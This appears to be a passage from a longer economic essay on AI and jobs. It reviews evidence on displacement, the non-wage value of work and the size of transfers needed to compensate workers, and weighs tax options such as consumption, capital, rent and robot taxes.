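The best-known modern evidence on what happens when a kind of work leaves a whole area comes from Chinese imports rather than automation. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared areas whose factories made goods that China was starting to export with areas whose factories did not. To avoid mistaking weak American demand for Chinese competition, they predicted each area's exposure from China's sales to other rich countries. Between 1990 and 2007, the more exposed areas had higher unemployment, fewer people in the labour force and lower wages. Rising imports explained about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment.

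In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment rates and incomes in areas exposed to Chinese imports were still lower in 2019, although import growth had levelled off around 2010. Economists might have expected people there to move away or change industry within a few years.

*Places versus People* (2025), their later paper with two other economists, followed individual workers and complicates this. After 2010 the exposed areas gained more jobs than they had lost. Nearly all the growth came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, often in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were, and their earnings never fully recovered.

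Economists still disagree about how many jobs the country lost to the imports. Comparing areas shows only which did worse, and can't measure benefits that reached every area, such as cheaper goods. Still, the pattern closely resembles what happened to the telephone operators. In both cases newcomers eventually found work in the local economy, but many of the people who had held the old jobs were left worse off.

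### AI up to late 2026

The evidence so far does not show that AI has displaced workers on a large scale. Economists at Anthropic measured how much of each occupation's work people already hand over to Claude, the company's AI model. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent of their tasks, while 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. Since late 2022, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers has moved almost in step with unemployment among those with no exposure. The economists could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point.

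Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that a July update from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached the same conclusion. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had argued that large and lasting job losses might be built into the technology.

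The disagreement is mostly about young people. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which used payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 6 to 16 percent, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. *No Widespread Displacement...*, which the same economists published in August 2026, found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Anthropic estimates that the rate at which people of that age start jobs in exposed occupations has dropped by 14 percent since 2022, with no drop among older workers. The 14 percent drop is only just statistically significant.

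The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, similarly found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment in those occupations has not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad sign that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, perhaps a weak economy, must explain at least part of the fall.

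Most of these results can be true together. If firms stop recruiting juniors but lay nobody off, unemployment among experienced workers stays flat. A graduate who can't get a first job in accounting may take a different job or go back to university, and in either case isn't counted as an unemployed accountant. The main dispute is over how much of the slowdown in youth hiring AI has caused, and the Canadian study is a good reason not to attribute all of it to AI.

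If AI is the cause, it has so far mainly hurt newcomers, who have found it harder to get hired, while people already in the job have mostly kept it. Among the operators, the women already in the job lost out, and their successors found similar work. The Pennsylvania method can't measure what newcomers lose when they aren't hired, because it compares people's earnings before and after losing a job.

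### Whether poorer workers gain more

The economists Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle are more optimistic. Their model predicts that large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) will raise average real income by 8.7 percent, according to *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a summary from the Berlin research institute RFBerlin. In the model, wages rise in every occupation, and poorer groups gain slightly more than richer ones. People who did not finish high school gain the most, at about 9.3 percent. Carpena and Galle contrast this with earlier waves of technology, which favoured the rich.

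In their model, an occupation's wage depends on whether AI replaces its workers or helps them, how much more customers buy when its output gets cheaper, and how easily its workers can move elsewhere. AI mostly affects well-paid desk work. Mechanics and drivers gain, much like the electricians in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. As people leave shrinking occupations, such as scientific technician jobs, the gains spread more evenly.

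These results depend on strong assumptions. Carpena and Galle took the productivity gains that management consultants got from AI in an experiment and scaled them to other jobs according to exposure. They acknowledge that if workers can't move easily, wages can fall in some occupations while the country as a whole gains. The displaced-worker studies suggest that workers who have to move lose pay. If AI raises pay by 8.7 percent for people who keep their jobs, a displaced worker who ends up earning 15 percent less than similar people who kept theirs makes 0.85 × 1.087, or about 92 percent of what they would have made without AI. Anyone whose pay settles more than 8 percent below that of their peers earns less than they would have without AI. In Davis and von Wachter's records, the average loss for long-serving men was still larger than 8 percent ten to twenty years after they lost their jobs,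 whether or not they lost them in a recession.

A poor group can therefore gain on average while its displaced members lose. Carpena and Galle's finding that the average gain would not go mainly to the rich still matters, because inequality between occupations is a different problem from the losses of people who have to change occupation.

### If there is no next job

All these estimates come from economies where displaced workers could look for other jobs. Long-serving men still earned 10 to 20 percent less on average after a decade or more, in a labour market where most people found work again. If most work had gone, a typical displaced worker would lose nearly all their pay. By Davis and von Wachter's arithmetic, someone who earned nothing for 20 years instead of a steady wage would lose about 13 years of pay, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 in their data.

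The method would also stop working, because it needs a large group of similar people who kept their jobs and whose pay shows what the displaced workers would have earned. In an economy with little paid work, the few people who still had jobs would be unusual, and automation would have changed their wages too. If it had lowered those wages, the comparison would understate the loss. Jacobson and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Pennsylvania, where people who kept their jobs at shrinking firms lost about a fifth as much as those who were laid off.

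If automation removed most work, later generations could not count on doing well either. The young women who became typists and waitresses instead of telephone operators, and the newcomers whom hospitals and schools hired in towns exposed to Chinese imports, found work that no machine could yet do, as farm workers had when they moved to factories.

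## Counting what work gives besides pay

If the state gave a displaced bookkeeper every dollar she would have earned, for as long as she would have earned it, she would lose no income. She might still be better or worse off than before, depending on the job's other benefits and its burdens.

The average American worker spends about 1,800 hours a year on the job, nearly a third of their waking hours, before any commuting. Some work is also dull, painful or dangerous, and injuries at work kill about 5,000 Americans a year. Economists usually treat work as a burden that people bear only for the pay, so in their standard model anyone who received the same money without working would be better off.

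*The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) summarises the social psychologist Marie Jahoda's theory that a job provides five things besides pay. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them an identity and status, and keeps them active. If Jahoda was right, a displaced worker whose income was fully replaced could still have lost a good deal.

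### Unemployment and lost income

Jahoda formed her ideas in Marienthal, an Austrian village where she studied unemployment in the early 1930s with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. The village depended on one factory, which closed in the Great Depression. The residents had plenty of time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Men walked slowly along the main street and kept stopping. One woman said that going back to the factory would be the happiest day of her life, and "not only for the money". But the families had lost most of their income as well as their work, so the study can't show which loss caused these changes.

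Gedikli and colleagues combined 29 later studies that followed the same people in and out of work, and found that unemployed people's wellbeing was 0.32 standard deviations lower than that of people with jobs. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, a gap of this size would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 37th from the bottom. The gap was wider for men than for women. For people out of work for more than a year or two, it was 0.76, or 0.53 without two results that were harder to compare.

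Unhappy people are also more likely to lose their jobs or fail to find new ones. Gedikli and colleagues found that low wellbeing predicted later unemployment more strongly than unemployment predicted later low wellbeing. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025) estimates that unemployment worsens mental health by only 0.19 standard deviations. Symptoms eased by about as much once people found work, as one would expect if unemployment had caused them, but the paper rates the certainty of the evidence for both effects as low.

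Business closures offer a better test because healthy and unhappy workers alike lose their jobs. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a review, lists an American study of older workers that found no link between losing a job in a closure and depression, although another study using the same survey linked involuntary job loss to depression. In a Belgian study from the same review, financial strain was associated with more depression, but becoming unemployed was not. Studies of life satisfaction give firmer evidence of harm beyond lost pay. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) reports that they consistently find a larger drop after job loss than the lost income can explain.

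### Work compared with cash in a refugee camp

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues tested the effects of work separately from those of income. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. One randomly chosen group worked about three days a week for two months. On each working day, they spent about two and a half hours walking around their part of the camp four times and noting what their neighbours were doing. A second group received the same amount of money for answering a weekly survey, and a third received only a small fee for answering it.

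Work raised a combined measure of wellbeing by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the third group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed, felt ill less often and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Life satisfaction, however, rose clearly in both the work and cash groups.

At the end, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers another week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work without pay, and 55 percent chose unpaid work over receiving 200 taka (about $2.50, roughly the average refugee's savings) for answering a short survey.

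The closest equivalent to this experiment in a rich country is in Marienthal itself, where the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident from 2020 to 2024. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the 62 participants and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months earlier. Nobody who completed the initial training and received a job offer turned it down. The first group reported higher wellbeing than those still waiting, but their income had also risen, from about €890 to €1,280 a month, and no group received only the money.

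Together the two studies give some idea of which of Jahoda's five benefits matter most.

| Benefit of work | Refugee camp | Marienthal job guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Daily structure | A calendar of shifts made no difference | Some gain, not statistically clear |
| Company | Half a conversation more per day, perhaps by chance | Some gain, not statistically clear |
| Shared purpose | Little sign that it mattered | Some gain, not statistically clear |
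| Status and identity | Higher standing in the family, mainly for men | Clear gain in recognition |
| Activity | Wellbeing fell with each day since the last shift | Clear gain |

In the camp, men who worked felt more valuable to their families, while men who received cash felt less valuable than before. Women felt more valuable in both groups. This suggests that the benefit came largely from being a provider, and that the same money without a job can feel like a handout. Hussam and colleagues experimentally varied few features of work, so they do not claim to have proved which ones mattered.

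### Lottery winners, pensioners and very short weeks

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after they won. Those with large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than those with small ones, and the difference lasted more than a decade. Unearned money evidently does not make people miserable. But an earlier study by Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned roughly $1,000 a year less. Most winners kept their jobs, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about life without a job.

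Hetschko and colleagues followed Germans into retirement between 1984 and 2009. People who retired from a job were, on average, as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. People who retired from long-term unemployment became more satisfied, although their days and incomes hardly changed. According to *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a summary by the same economists on VoxEU, a typical man in this group gained about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain was nearly 0.7 if he had been looking for a job. For comparison, getting married raises satisfaction by about 0.2 points.

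Hetschko and colleagues attribute this to a change in social expectations. People expect a man of 58 to have a job but don't expect a pensioner to have one, so not working is seen as failure before retirement and as normal afterward. An earlier finding fits this explanation. Long-term unemployed Germans felt about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, because they spent less time on unpleasant activities, but they were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. But retirement also ends the job search, and that relief could explain part of the gain. The comparison also includes only people who did not want to go back to work.

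If the expectation of having a job is what matters, a very small job might satisfy it. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues tracked almost 85,000 British people of working age from 2009 to 2018 and compared each person's mental health in and out of work. Unemployed men who moved into jobs of eight hours a week or less gained about 60 percent as much as those who moved into jobs of 36 to 40 hours, and the figure for women was about 80 percent. The refugees' job was similarly small, at about seven and a half hours a week.

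Some groups did not fit the pattern. Men who had been out of the labour force, often because of illness, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours, and women's life satisfaction barely changed with work at all. The people in very small jobs were also unusual, and some of them may have chosen short hours because the rest of their lives suited it. Even so, a few hours can't do much to structure a week, so these results are easier to explain by status and a sense of usefulness than by routine. (Trials of a four-day week, which cut the hours of people who already have full-time jobs, test something different.)

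### Whether joblessness hurts because it is unwanted or unusual

Nearly all the unemployed people in these studies wanted a job, and in most places nearly everyone around them had one. If most work disappeared, being jobless would no longer be unusual, and it might no longer be unwanted. How far the evidence applies to such a world depends on how much of the harm comes from wanting a job and how much comes from being unusual in not having one.

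In *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain felt better when more people in their region or household were also unemployed, and that the effect was much stronger for men. Economists have since found similar patterns in Australia, South Africa and Germany. In Switzerland, unemployment hurt less in places where voters showed a weaker work ethic in a referendum on benefits. Gedikli and colleagues' evidence on work norms is weaker. Unemployment seemed to do far more damage in countries with strong norms, but the difference almost vanished when they included one very large study.

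In a study of 10,702 people over 17 years, cited by the British research centre What Works Wellbeing, high local unemployment softened the effect of unemployment on mental health, but unemployed people still did worse than those in secure jobs. The gap also narrows partly because workers do worse. Clark (2001), in *Unemployment As A Social Norm*, an earlier version of his paper, reports that people with jobs often have lower wellbeing when others around them are unemployed. Even the worst-hit British regions had far more workers than unemployed people, so these studies can't show what would happen if nine people in ten had no job.

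The refugee camp comes closer to a society where most people don't work, since only 11 percent of the refugees had worked in the previous month. Yet a few hours of work helped them a great deal. Most people in Marienthal were also out of work, and being out of work together did not make them feel better. Both cases are evidence against the idea that joblessness would stop hurting once it became common. But in both places people had grown up expecting to work and had lost their work through a disaster. The refugees had also lost their homes and their freedom to move. They spent about eight hours a day napping, sitting idle or on other leisure, with little to choose from. A well-paid citizen of a rich country would not have to live that way.

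Unlike the unemployed, retirees have a secure income and accept that they no longer work. Retirement probably hurts little because it is voluntary and normal. So the evidence that joblessness lowers wellbeing applies almost fully to a worker whom automation displaces while most people still have jobs, but less, by an unknown amount, to a society that has stopped expecting people to work. The people most at risk would be those who build their lives around their jobs and then lose them during the change. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Cowen says he thinks losing status hurts more than losing income, and he expects lawyers and consultants to suffer because they have the most status to lose.

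Nobody has observed a generation that grew up without expecting to work, and today's pensioners can look back on a career. The German results are a little reassuring because people who were unemployed just before retiring returned to the satisfaction they had reported before losing their jobs, but they too had worked for much of their lives.

### Philosophers on life without work

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and that society should welcome its end. But he worries that if machines cure diseases and design bridges, people will lose the chance to achieve things that matter, whether or not anyone pays them. He favors a life built around games and similar pursuits, in which people set their own goals and skill still counts, even though nothing practical depends on the result.

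In *A World Without Work* (2020), the economist Daniel Susskind argues that people exaggerate the connection between work and meaning, since many workers find little meaning in their jobs. He wants governments to plan for leisure as they now plan for employment, and to ask people who live on public payments to contribute to their communities in return.

In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog identify four goods that people find in work: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. People can find all of these elsewhere, but Gheaus and Herzog argue that paid work gives most people their best chance because it takes up so much of their time. This is a good reason to care about the quality of jobs today, but a weaker reason to preserve jobs if automation frees the time they take up.

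The disagreement is largely about contribution. Games can provide excellence, company and some recognition, but nobody needs the result. The refugee men felt better when their families needed what they brought home, which suggests that Danaher's games would not give people a sense of contributing. Caring for a parent or coaching a team would do so without pay, though perhaps only if neighbours respected that work as much as they now respect a job.

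### The case for subsidising jobs

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if people get meaning from their jobs, subsidising jobs is a better way to share the gains from technology than unconditional grants such as a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone). If the accountant whose work is worth $6 an hour, because computers can do it for that, needs $30 an hour to match her old pay, the state could pay her $30 for each hour she used to work or add $24 to a $6 wage. The subsidy is cheaper because she produces something, and she also keeps the social contact and standing that come with a job.

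One objection to a subsidy is that with an unconditional grant, she could still take the $6 job if she valued it, and people who would rather do something else could do that instead. The refugees understood the value of working well enough to do it for nothing. The case for a subsidy is stronger if employers don't offer the $6 job, which might happen because minimum wage laws forbid it or because employers think staff on very low pay would not work hard. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss both obstacles elsewhere in their paper. A subsidy could also help if people underestimate how much they would miss working, or if one person's job benefits the neighbours.

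The Marienthal job guarantee shows that such a scheme can work on a small scale. It temporarily raised the employment service's spending by 28 percent, but participants' extra income fully matched the increase, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that it displaced ordinary jobs. However, participants did work that a town could plausibly want from people. A subsidised accountant who knew that a computer could do her job for less might not feel needed, and neither experiment tested this. Korinek and Stiglitz call whether work has such value a philosophical question and point out that most people find meaning after they retire.

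### Putting a sum of money on the loss

The non-wage loss has to be expressed in money to be compared with the gains from automation. One method uses surveys to estimate how much wellbeing changes with work and with income, then calculates how much extra income would make up for having no job. The next table applies this method to Kamerāde and colleagues' estimates. Their comparison already holds household income constant, so the last column shows the income people would need without work as a multiple of their old income.

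| Group and measure | Effect of working 36–40 hours instead of being unemployed | Effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income | Income needed without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, mental health (0–36) | 1.78 | 0.29 | 460 times |
| Women, mental health (0–36) | 1.16 | 0.24 | 126 times |
| Men, life satisfaction (1–7) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 485 million times |
| Women, life satisfaction (1–7) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.3 times |

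Three of these sums are absurdly large because they divide by the effect of income on wellbeing, measured from yearly changes in reported income. Those changes are often temporary or mistaken, so they seem to have little effect. The fourth sum looks reasonable, but the effect of work behind it is too small to distinguish from zero. Income from lottery wins would give a more reliable estimate, because chance decides who receives it.

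The other method is to observe what people give up to work. The 200 taka that most of the refugees gave up is only a lower limit on the value of a week's work, apart from pay, in a place with little else to do. It can't be used to estimate what a job is worth to a bookkeeper in Ohio. For some people that value would be negative. A worker who hated a dangerous job might be just as happy without it on nine-tenths of the old pay.

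When a technology adds little output, even small non-pay effects of losing work can determine whether owners could fully compensate workers and still be better off. In case B, the invented country where output barely rises, workers lose 20 units of pay and owners gain 25. If workers also lose something worth a tenth of their original 60 units, full compensation costs 26, more than the owners gain. If the free time is instead worth a tenth of their old pay, full compensation costs 14. In case A, where output doubles and owners gain 140, the same assumptions put the cost between 34 and 46, which the owners could easily pay.

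## Working out how much must be transferred and which taxes could raise it

On the no-AI path, workers would receive the old labour share of whatever the country would have produced. With automation they receive a smaller share of a larger output. The difference between these two amounts is the transfer that would keep workers as a group from losing, and dividing it by the new output shows what part of the country's income it would take:

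Transfer as a share of new output = old labour share × (no-AI output ÷ new output) − new labour share

If the result is negative, workers are better off even without a transfer. Measured against the ten-year no-AI path, the required transfer in case A is 0.60 × (122 ÷ 200) − 0.10, or about 27 percent of output.

### Tabarrok's three cases

Case A is hypothetical, and Tabarrok thinks realistic transfers would be much smaller. In his September 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he applies the same reasoning to three views of AI, looking ten years ahead.

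| View | Growth per year | Output compared with the no-AI path | Labour share | Transfer, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, following Acemoglu | 2.1% | +1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimist, including Cowen and Tabarrok himself | 4.1% | +23% | 51.4% | None |
| Techno-optimist, following Amodei | 10% | +113% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

In the techno-optimist case, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income. An economy that starts at 100 reaches 259 after ten years, compared with 122 without AI. Workers need 28.2 percent of the 259 to match their no-AI income (0.60 × 122 ÷ 259). They receive 22.9 percent, so the required transfer is 5.3 percent of output. Before the transfer, workers receive about 59 units, slightly less than the 60 they started with and well below the 73 they would have had without AI. Owners receive 200 units instead of 49, and would still have 186 after paying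 the 14 that workers are short.

The size of the transfer depends heavily on growth. If the labour share fell to 22.9 percent, the transfer would be 14 percent of output with growth of 7 percent a year, and 22 percent with growth of 5 percent. Tabarrok acknowledges that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labour share collapses and growth stays ordinary. He combines a very low labour share with very fast growth because techno-optimists expect both, but the formula does not link them. So-so automation, for example, would lower the labour share and add almost nothing to output.

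The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues do connect the two, and the transfer they imply depends heavily on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the formula gives a transfer of about zero, because total labour income is almost the same as without AI. In their run with scarce capital, it gives about 8 percent of output. If investors supply unlimited capital at the old price, workers as a group gain about 7 percent.

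### Compensating the people who lose

In the extreme scenario, a transfer of zero would not help an unemployed analyst whose loss is offset by an electrician's gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping the income of cognitive occupations at its no-AI level would take transfers worth some 9 percent of GDP, about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. They add that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

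The 9 percent is only a rough guide to what displaced workers would need. It includes all the pay lost in cognitive occupations, although some of the workers who left have found other jobs. But it leaves out the pay cut that displaced workers usually take in a new occupation.

Scarce capital makes compensation harder. In the bad combination of assumptions described earlier, where output rises by only 7.2 percent, the transfer to cognitive workers equals 84 percent of the rise in GDP. Korinek and colleagues' conclusion that compensation would then consume most of the gains is too gloomy, because the winners gain more than total output rises. If cognitive workers lose 6 units while output rises by 7.2, everyone else gains 13.2 and could pay the 6 and still be 7.2 ahead. Without ending up worse off, the winners could give up about 2.2 units for every unit that reached cognitive workers. That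 leaves less room for waste than in the extreme scenario, where the limit is about 3.7, but more than in case B, where it is 1.25.

The same problem could make Tabarrok's 5.3 percent much too low. Suppose, as a worst case, that a quarter of workers keep their jobs and collect the whole 22.9 percent of output, while the other three-quarters earn nothing. The displaced workers would need 21 percent of output to match their no-AI pay. The 5.3 percent figure is lower because it relies on average pay, which includes the more than tripled pay of those who kept their jobs. A state could recover some of this by taxing the high earners, but it would have to collect the money and send it to the displaced workers.

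Neither figure includes the non-monetary benefits of work or the value of free time. If the lost non-monetary benefits were worth a tenth of workers' no-AI pay, the techno-optimist transfer would rise from 5.3 to about 8 percent of output. If workers instead valued their free time at a tenth of that pay, the transfer would fall to 2.5 percent.

Tabarrok suggests that the state could provide much of the compensation by cutting federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of GDP, and taxing consumption instead. Workers would keep more of their wages, and people living on profits and old savings would pay more. However, if the labour share fell from 60 to 22.9 percent, payroll taxes would raise only about 2.3 percent of GDP at the same rates, so abolishing them could cover less than half of the transfer. The cut would also give nothing to people without wages, for whom Tabarrok would add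 direct transfers.

### Why current taxes may raise less

Most governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. If the rates are 35 and 20 percent, revenue in the extreme scenario falls from 29 percent of output to about 27 percent as income moves from wages to capital. But output is a third larger, so the state collects 35 units instead of 29. Whether this counts as a smaller tax base depends on whether the state needs a fixed amount of money or a fixed share of output.

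ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* models US tax revenue in dollars, starting from $4.7 trillion when the labour share is 57 percent. Because the economy grows, the labour share would have to fall to about 52 percent within a year for revenue not to rise, and to roughly 21 percent by the tenth year for revenue to be below its starting level. ITIF considers such declines close to implausible, since the labour share has fallen by an average of only about 0.1 percent a year over 73 years. It expects displaced workers to find new occupations, and it opposes shifting taxes towards capital in advance because it thinks this would discourage investment.

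ITIF is right that a modest fall in the labour share would not bankrupt the state. But its model assumes that growth continues at the past rate, and the revenue it projects rises by about 4 percent a year, which seems to include inflation. A government that collected the same number of dollars ten years later could buy much less with them. It would also have to pay nurses and teachers wages closer to what they could earn elsewhere. At ITIF's 17 percent tax rate on labour, a fall in the labour share from 57 to 21 percent would reduce revenue by about 6 percent of GDP, more than Tabarrok's entire transfer.

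In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) start from official projections of the American federal budget over 30 years. Without additional effects from AI, federal debt rises from 101 to 175 percent of GDP in these projections.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
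|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49% |
| Jobs go and others appear | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49% |
| Capital wins, with permanent job losses | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% |

The last scenario has twice the extra growth but no greater reduction in debt. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect only 15 percent of the extra capital income, compared with the 25.9 percent that the richest fifth pay on average. They assume that half of this income comes from new investments that only just repay their cost, which the tax code taxes lightly, and the rest from existing assets and unusually high profits. They also allow for evasion. If the government collected 25.9 percent instead, the debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP.

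They also warn that much of the improvement may not be real. In the scenario where everyone gains, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Congress would have to let pensions fall behind wages and let defence, schools and research take a smaller share of GDP, which it has rarely done for long.

The tension is sharper in Europe because taxes pay for most health care and education. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union. In its scenario, machines take over an additional 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and output rises by 12 percent. If public services grow as people demand more of them, the deficit widens by nearly 1 percent of output, almost entirely because income has moved to lightly taxed capital. If governments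 hold services fixed, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. The model has no unemployment, so it leaves out the benefit payments that a real wave of displacement would add.

### Consumption, capital income and rents

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe how taxes might change as labour's share of income falls. They divide the future into a post-labour stage, in which people earn little from work but still account for most consumption, and an AGI stage, in which AI systems also use much of what the economy produces.

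People work less when wages are taxed heavily, so revenue from a wage tax peaks at some rate. The most the tax can raise, as a share of output, is L ÷ (1 + *e* × L), where L is the labour share and *e* measures how strongly people's hours respond to their take-home pay. With *e* at 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, 21 percent when it is 22.9 percent, and 5 percent when it is 5 percent. No government today taxes wages anywhere near the peak rate, so governments would not reach the limit soon, but it approaches zero as the labour share does.

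Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax in the post-labour stage. A 25 percent tax on spending leaves people in the same position as a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth, because under either one $125 buys $100 worth of goods. A consumption tax therefore taxes fortunes built before it took effect, and it does not make saving less attractive than spending.

A tax on capital income discourages saving. A dollar invested for 30 years at 5 percent grows to $4.32. If the state takes 40 percent of the return each year, the dollar grows to $2.43. The tax therefore takes 44 percent of what the saver could have bought, while someone who spends the dollar immediately pays nothing. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government could abolish such a tax, raise the consumption tax and adjust the tax on wages so that nobody would lose.

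They acknowledge that the proof can fail if people's earning power changes over time or if they can't borrow against future income. Displaced workers are in that position, so the proof applies less well to them than to the average saver. Not all economists accept that the state should leave ordinary returns untaxed even now. Korinek and Lockwood themselves would tax these returns if evasion, or people doing more for themselves at home, limited what a consumption tax could raise.

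A consumption tax would need a high rate. American taxes of all kinds raise about a quarter of GDP, and consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so a consumption tax that replaced all the others would need a rate of 37.5 percent. Collecting Tabarrok's 5.3 percent of GDP as well would add another 8 points. Displaced workers would also pay the tax when they bought things, so their transfers would have to be larger to compensate. Dynan and colleagues mention exempting a moderate amount of spending.

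Albrecht's objection that taxing capital could lower wages is strong while some tasks still need people, but loses its force when none do. In the invented country with 20 workers, when machines could do 70 percent of tasks, a tax that kept investors from adding the last 20 of about 100 machines would cut every worker's pay by more than a fifth. Once machines could do every task, the tax would not lower wages at all, although a tax that slowed investment would still leave less output to share.

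Capital taxes also reach wealth that its owners never spend, which a consumption tax misses. If large fortunes bring political power, as Trammell and Patel fear, it matters who holds even unspent wealth. Dynan and colleagues review Zachary Liscow's proposal to restore higher income and corporate tax rates and to end the rule that wipes out tax on an asset's gains when its owner dies. They also review California's proposed 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth, spread over five years. The economists who support it estimate that billionaires there paid only 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in personal income tax from 2023 to 2025.

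Taxing economic rent has the best theoretical case. Nobody made the land under a city, so a tax on its value does not reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare minerals and datasets that nobody can copy. Monopoly profits also qualify, but it is hard to separate rent from the reward for taking a risk. An AI company that earns a fortune may be one of twenty that tried, and investors might not have funded any of them if they had expected the state to take the winner's profits.

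A cash-flow tax falls only on profit above the return that investors require. Suppose the state refunds 30 percent of every investment when a firm makes it and then takes 30 percent of what comes back. If investors require a 10 percent return, a firm that invests $100 and receives $110 a year later gets $30 now and pays $33 later. Those amounts are worth the same at that rate, so the tax costs the firm nothing overall. If it receives $150 instead, it pays $45, and the additional $12 is 30 percent of the extra $40 in profit. To be fair to firms that fail, the state must also refund their losses, which governments find difficult.

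Rents may also be too small at first to fully compensate displaced workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model of a monopoly AI supplier, the supplier's profits initially grow more slowly than the losses of the workers its AI replaces. Until AI has improved, a profit tax can't pay for full compensation, so the government also has to tax the workers whose pay AI raises.

### Robots and tokens

A robot tax charges firms for using machines that replace workers. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the standard argument against it. If the state taxes a machine, some firms will produce the same goods by a more expensive method, and the country will have less to share. It is better to let firms produce as cheaply as they can and tax what people earn or spend.

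The argument assumes that the state can tax people well enough afterwards. In 2022 Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied a government that can see people's incomes but can't charge different taxes to routine and non-routine workers. A robot tax raises the wages of routine workers, whom robots replace, and lowers those of non-routine workers, whom robots help. This narrows the pay gap directly, whereas an income tax can narrow it only by making work less worthwhile. They found that the government should tax robots while routine workers who can't retrain are still working, and stop once they have retired, because younger people can choose other occupations.

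In 2023 Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning found that inequality can justify some tax on robots, but that the best rate is small, at most a few percent, and may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the case for taxing AI begins when office workers start to consider manual jobs. These findings apply to economies in which some workers still have a better occupation to aim for, so they offer little guidance on one where most work has gone.

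A robot tax is also a poor way to raise money if it works. In the earlier example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a worker cost 100 and AI could do the job for 80. A 30 percent profit tax would cut the firm's saving from 20 to 14, and the firm would still replace the worker and pay the tax. A tax of 25 on each use of AI would raise its cost to 105, so the firm would keep the worker and the state would collect nothing. (Whether slowing automation is worthwhile for its own sake is a separate question.)

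Robots are also hard to define. At a self-checkout kiosk, for example, the customer, not the machine, scans the groceries. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the South Korean policy that people call the first robot tax concerned a tax credit for investment in automation, not a charge on robots.

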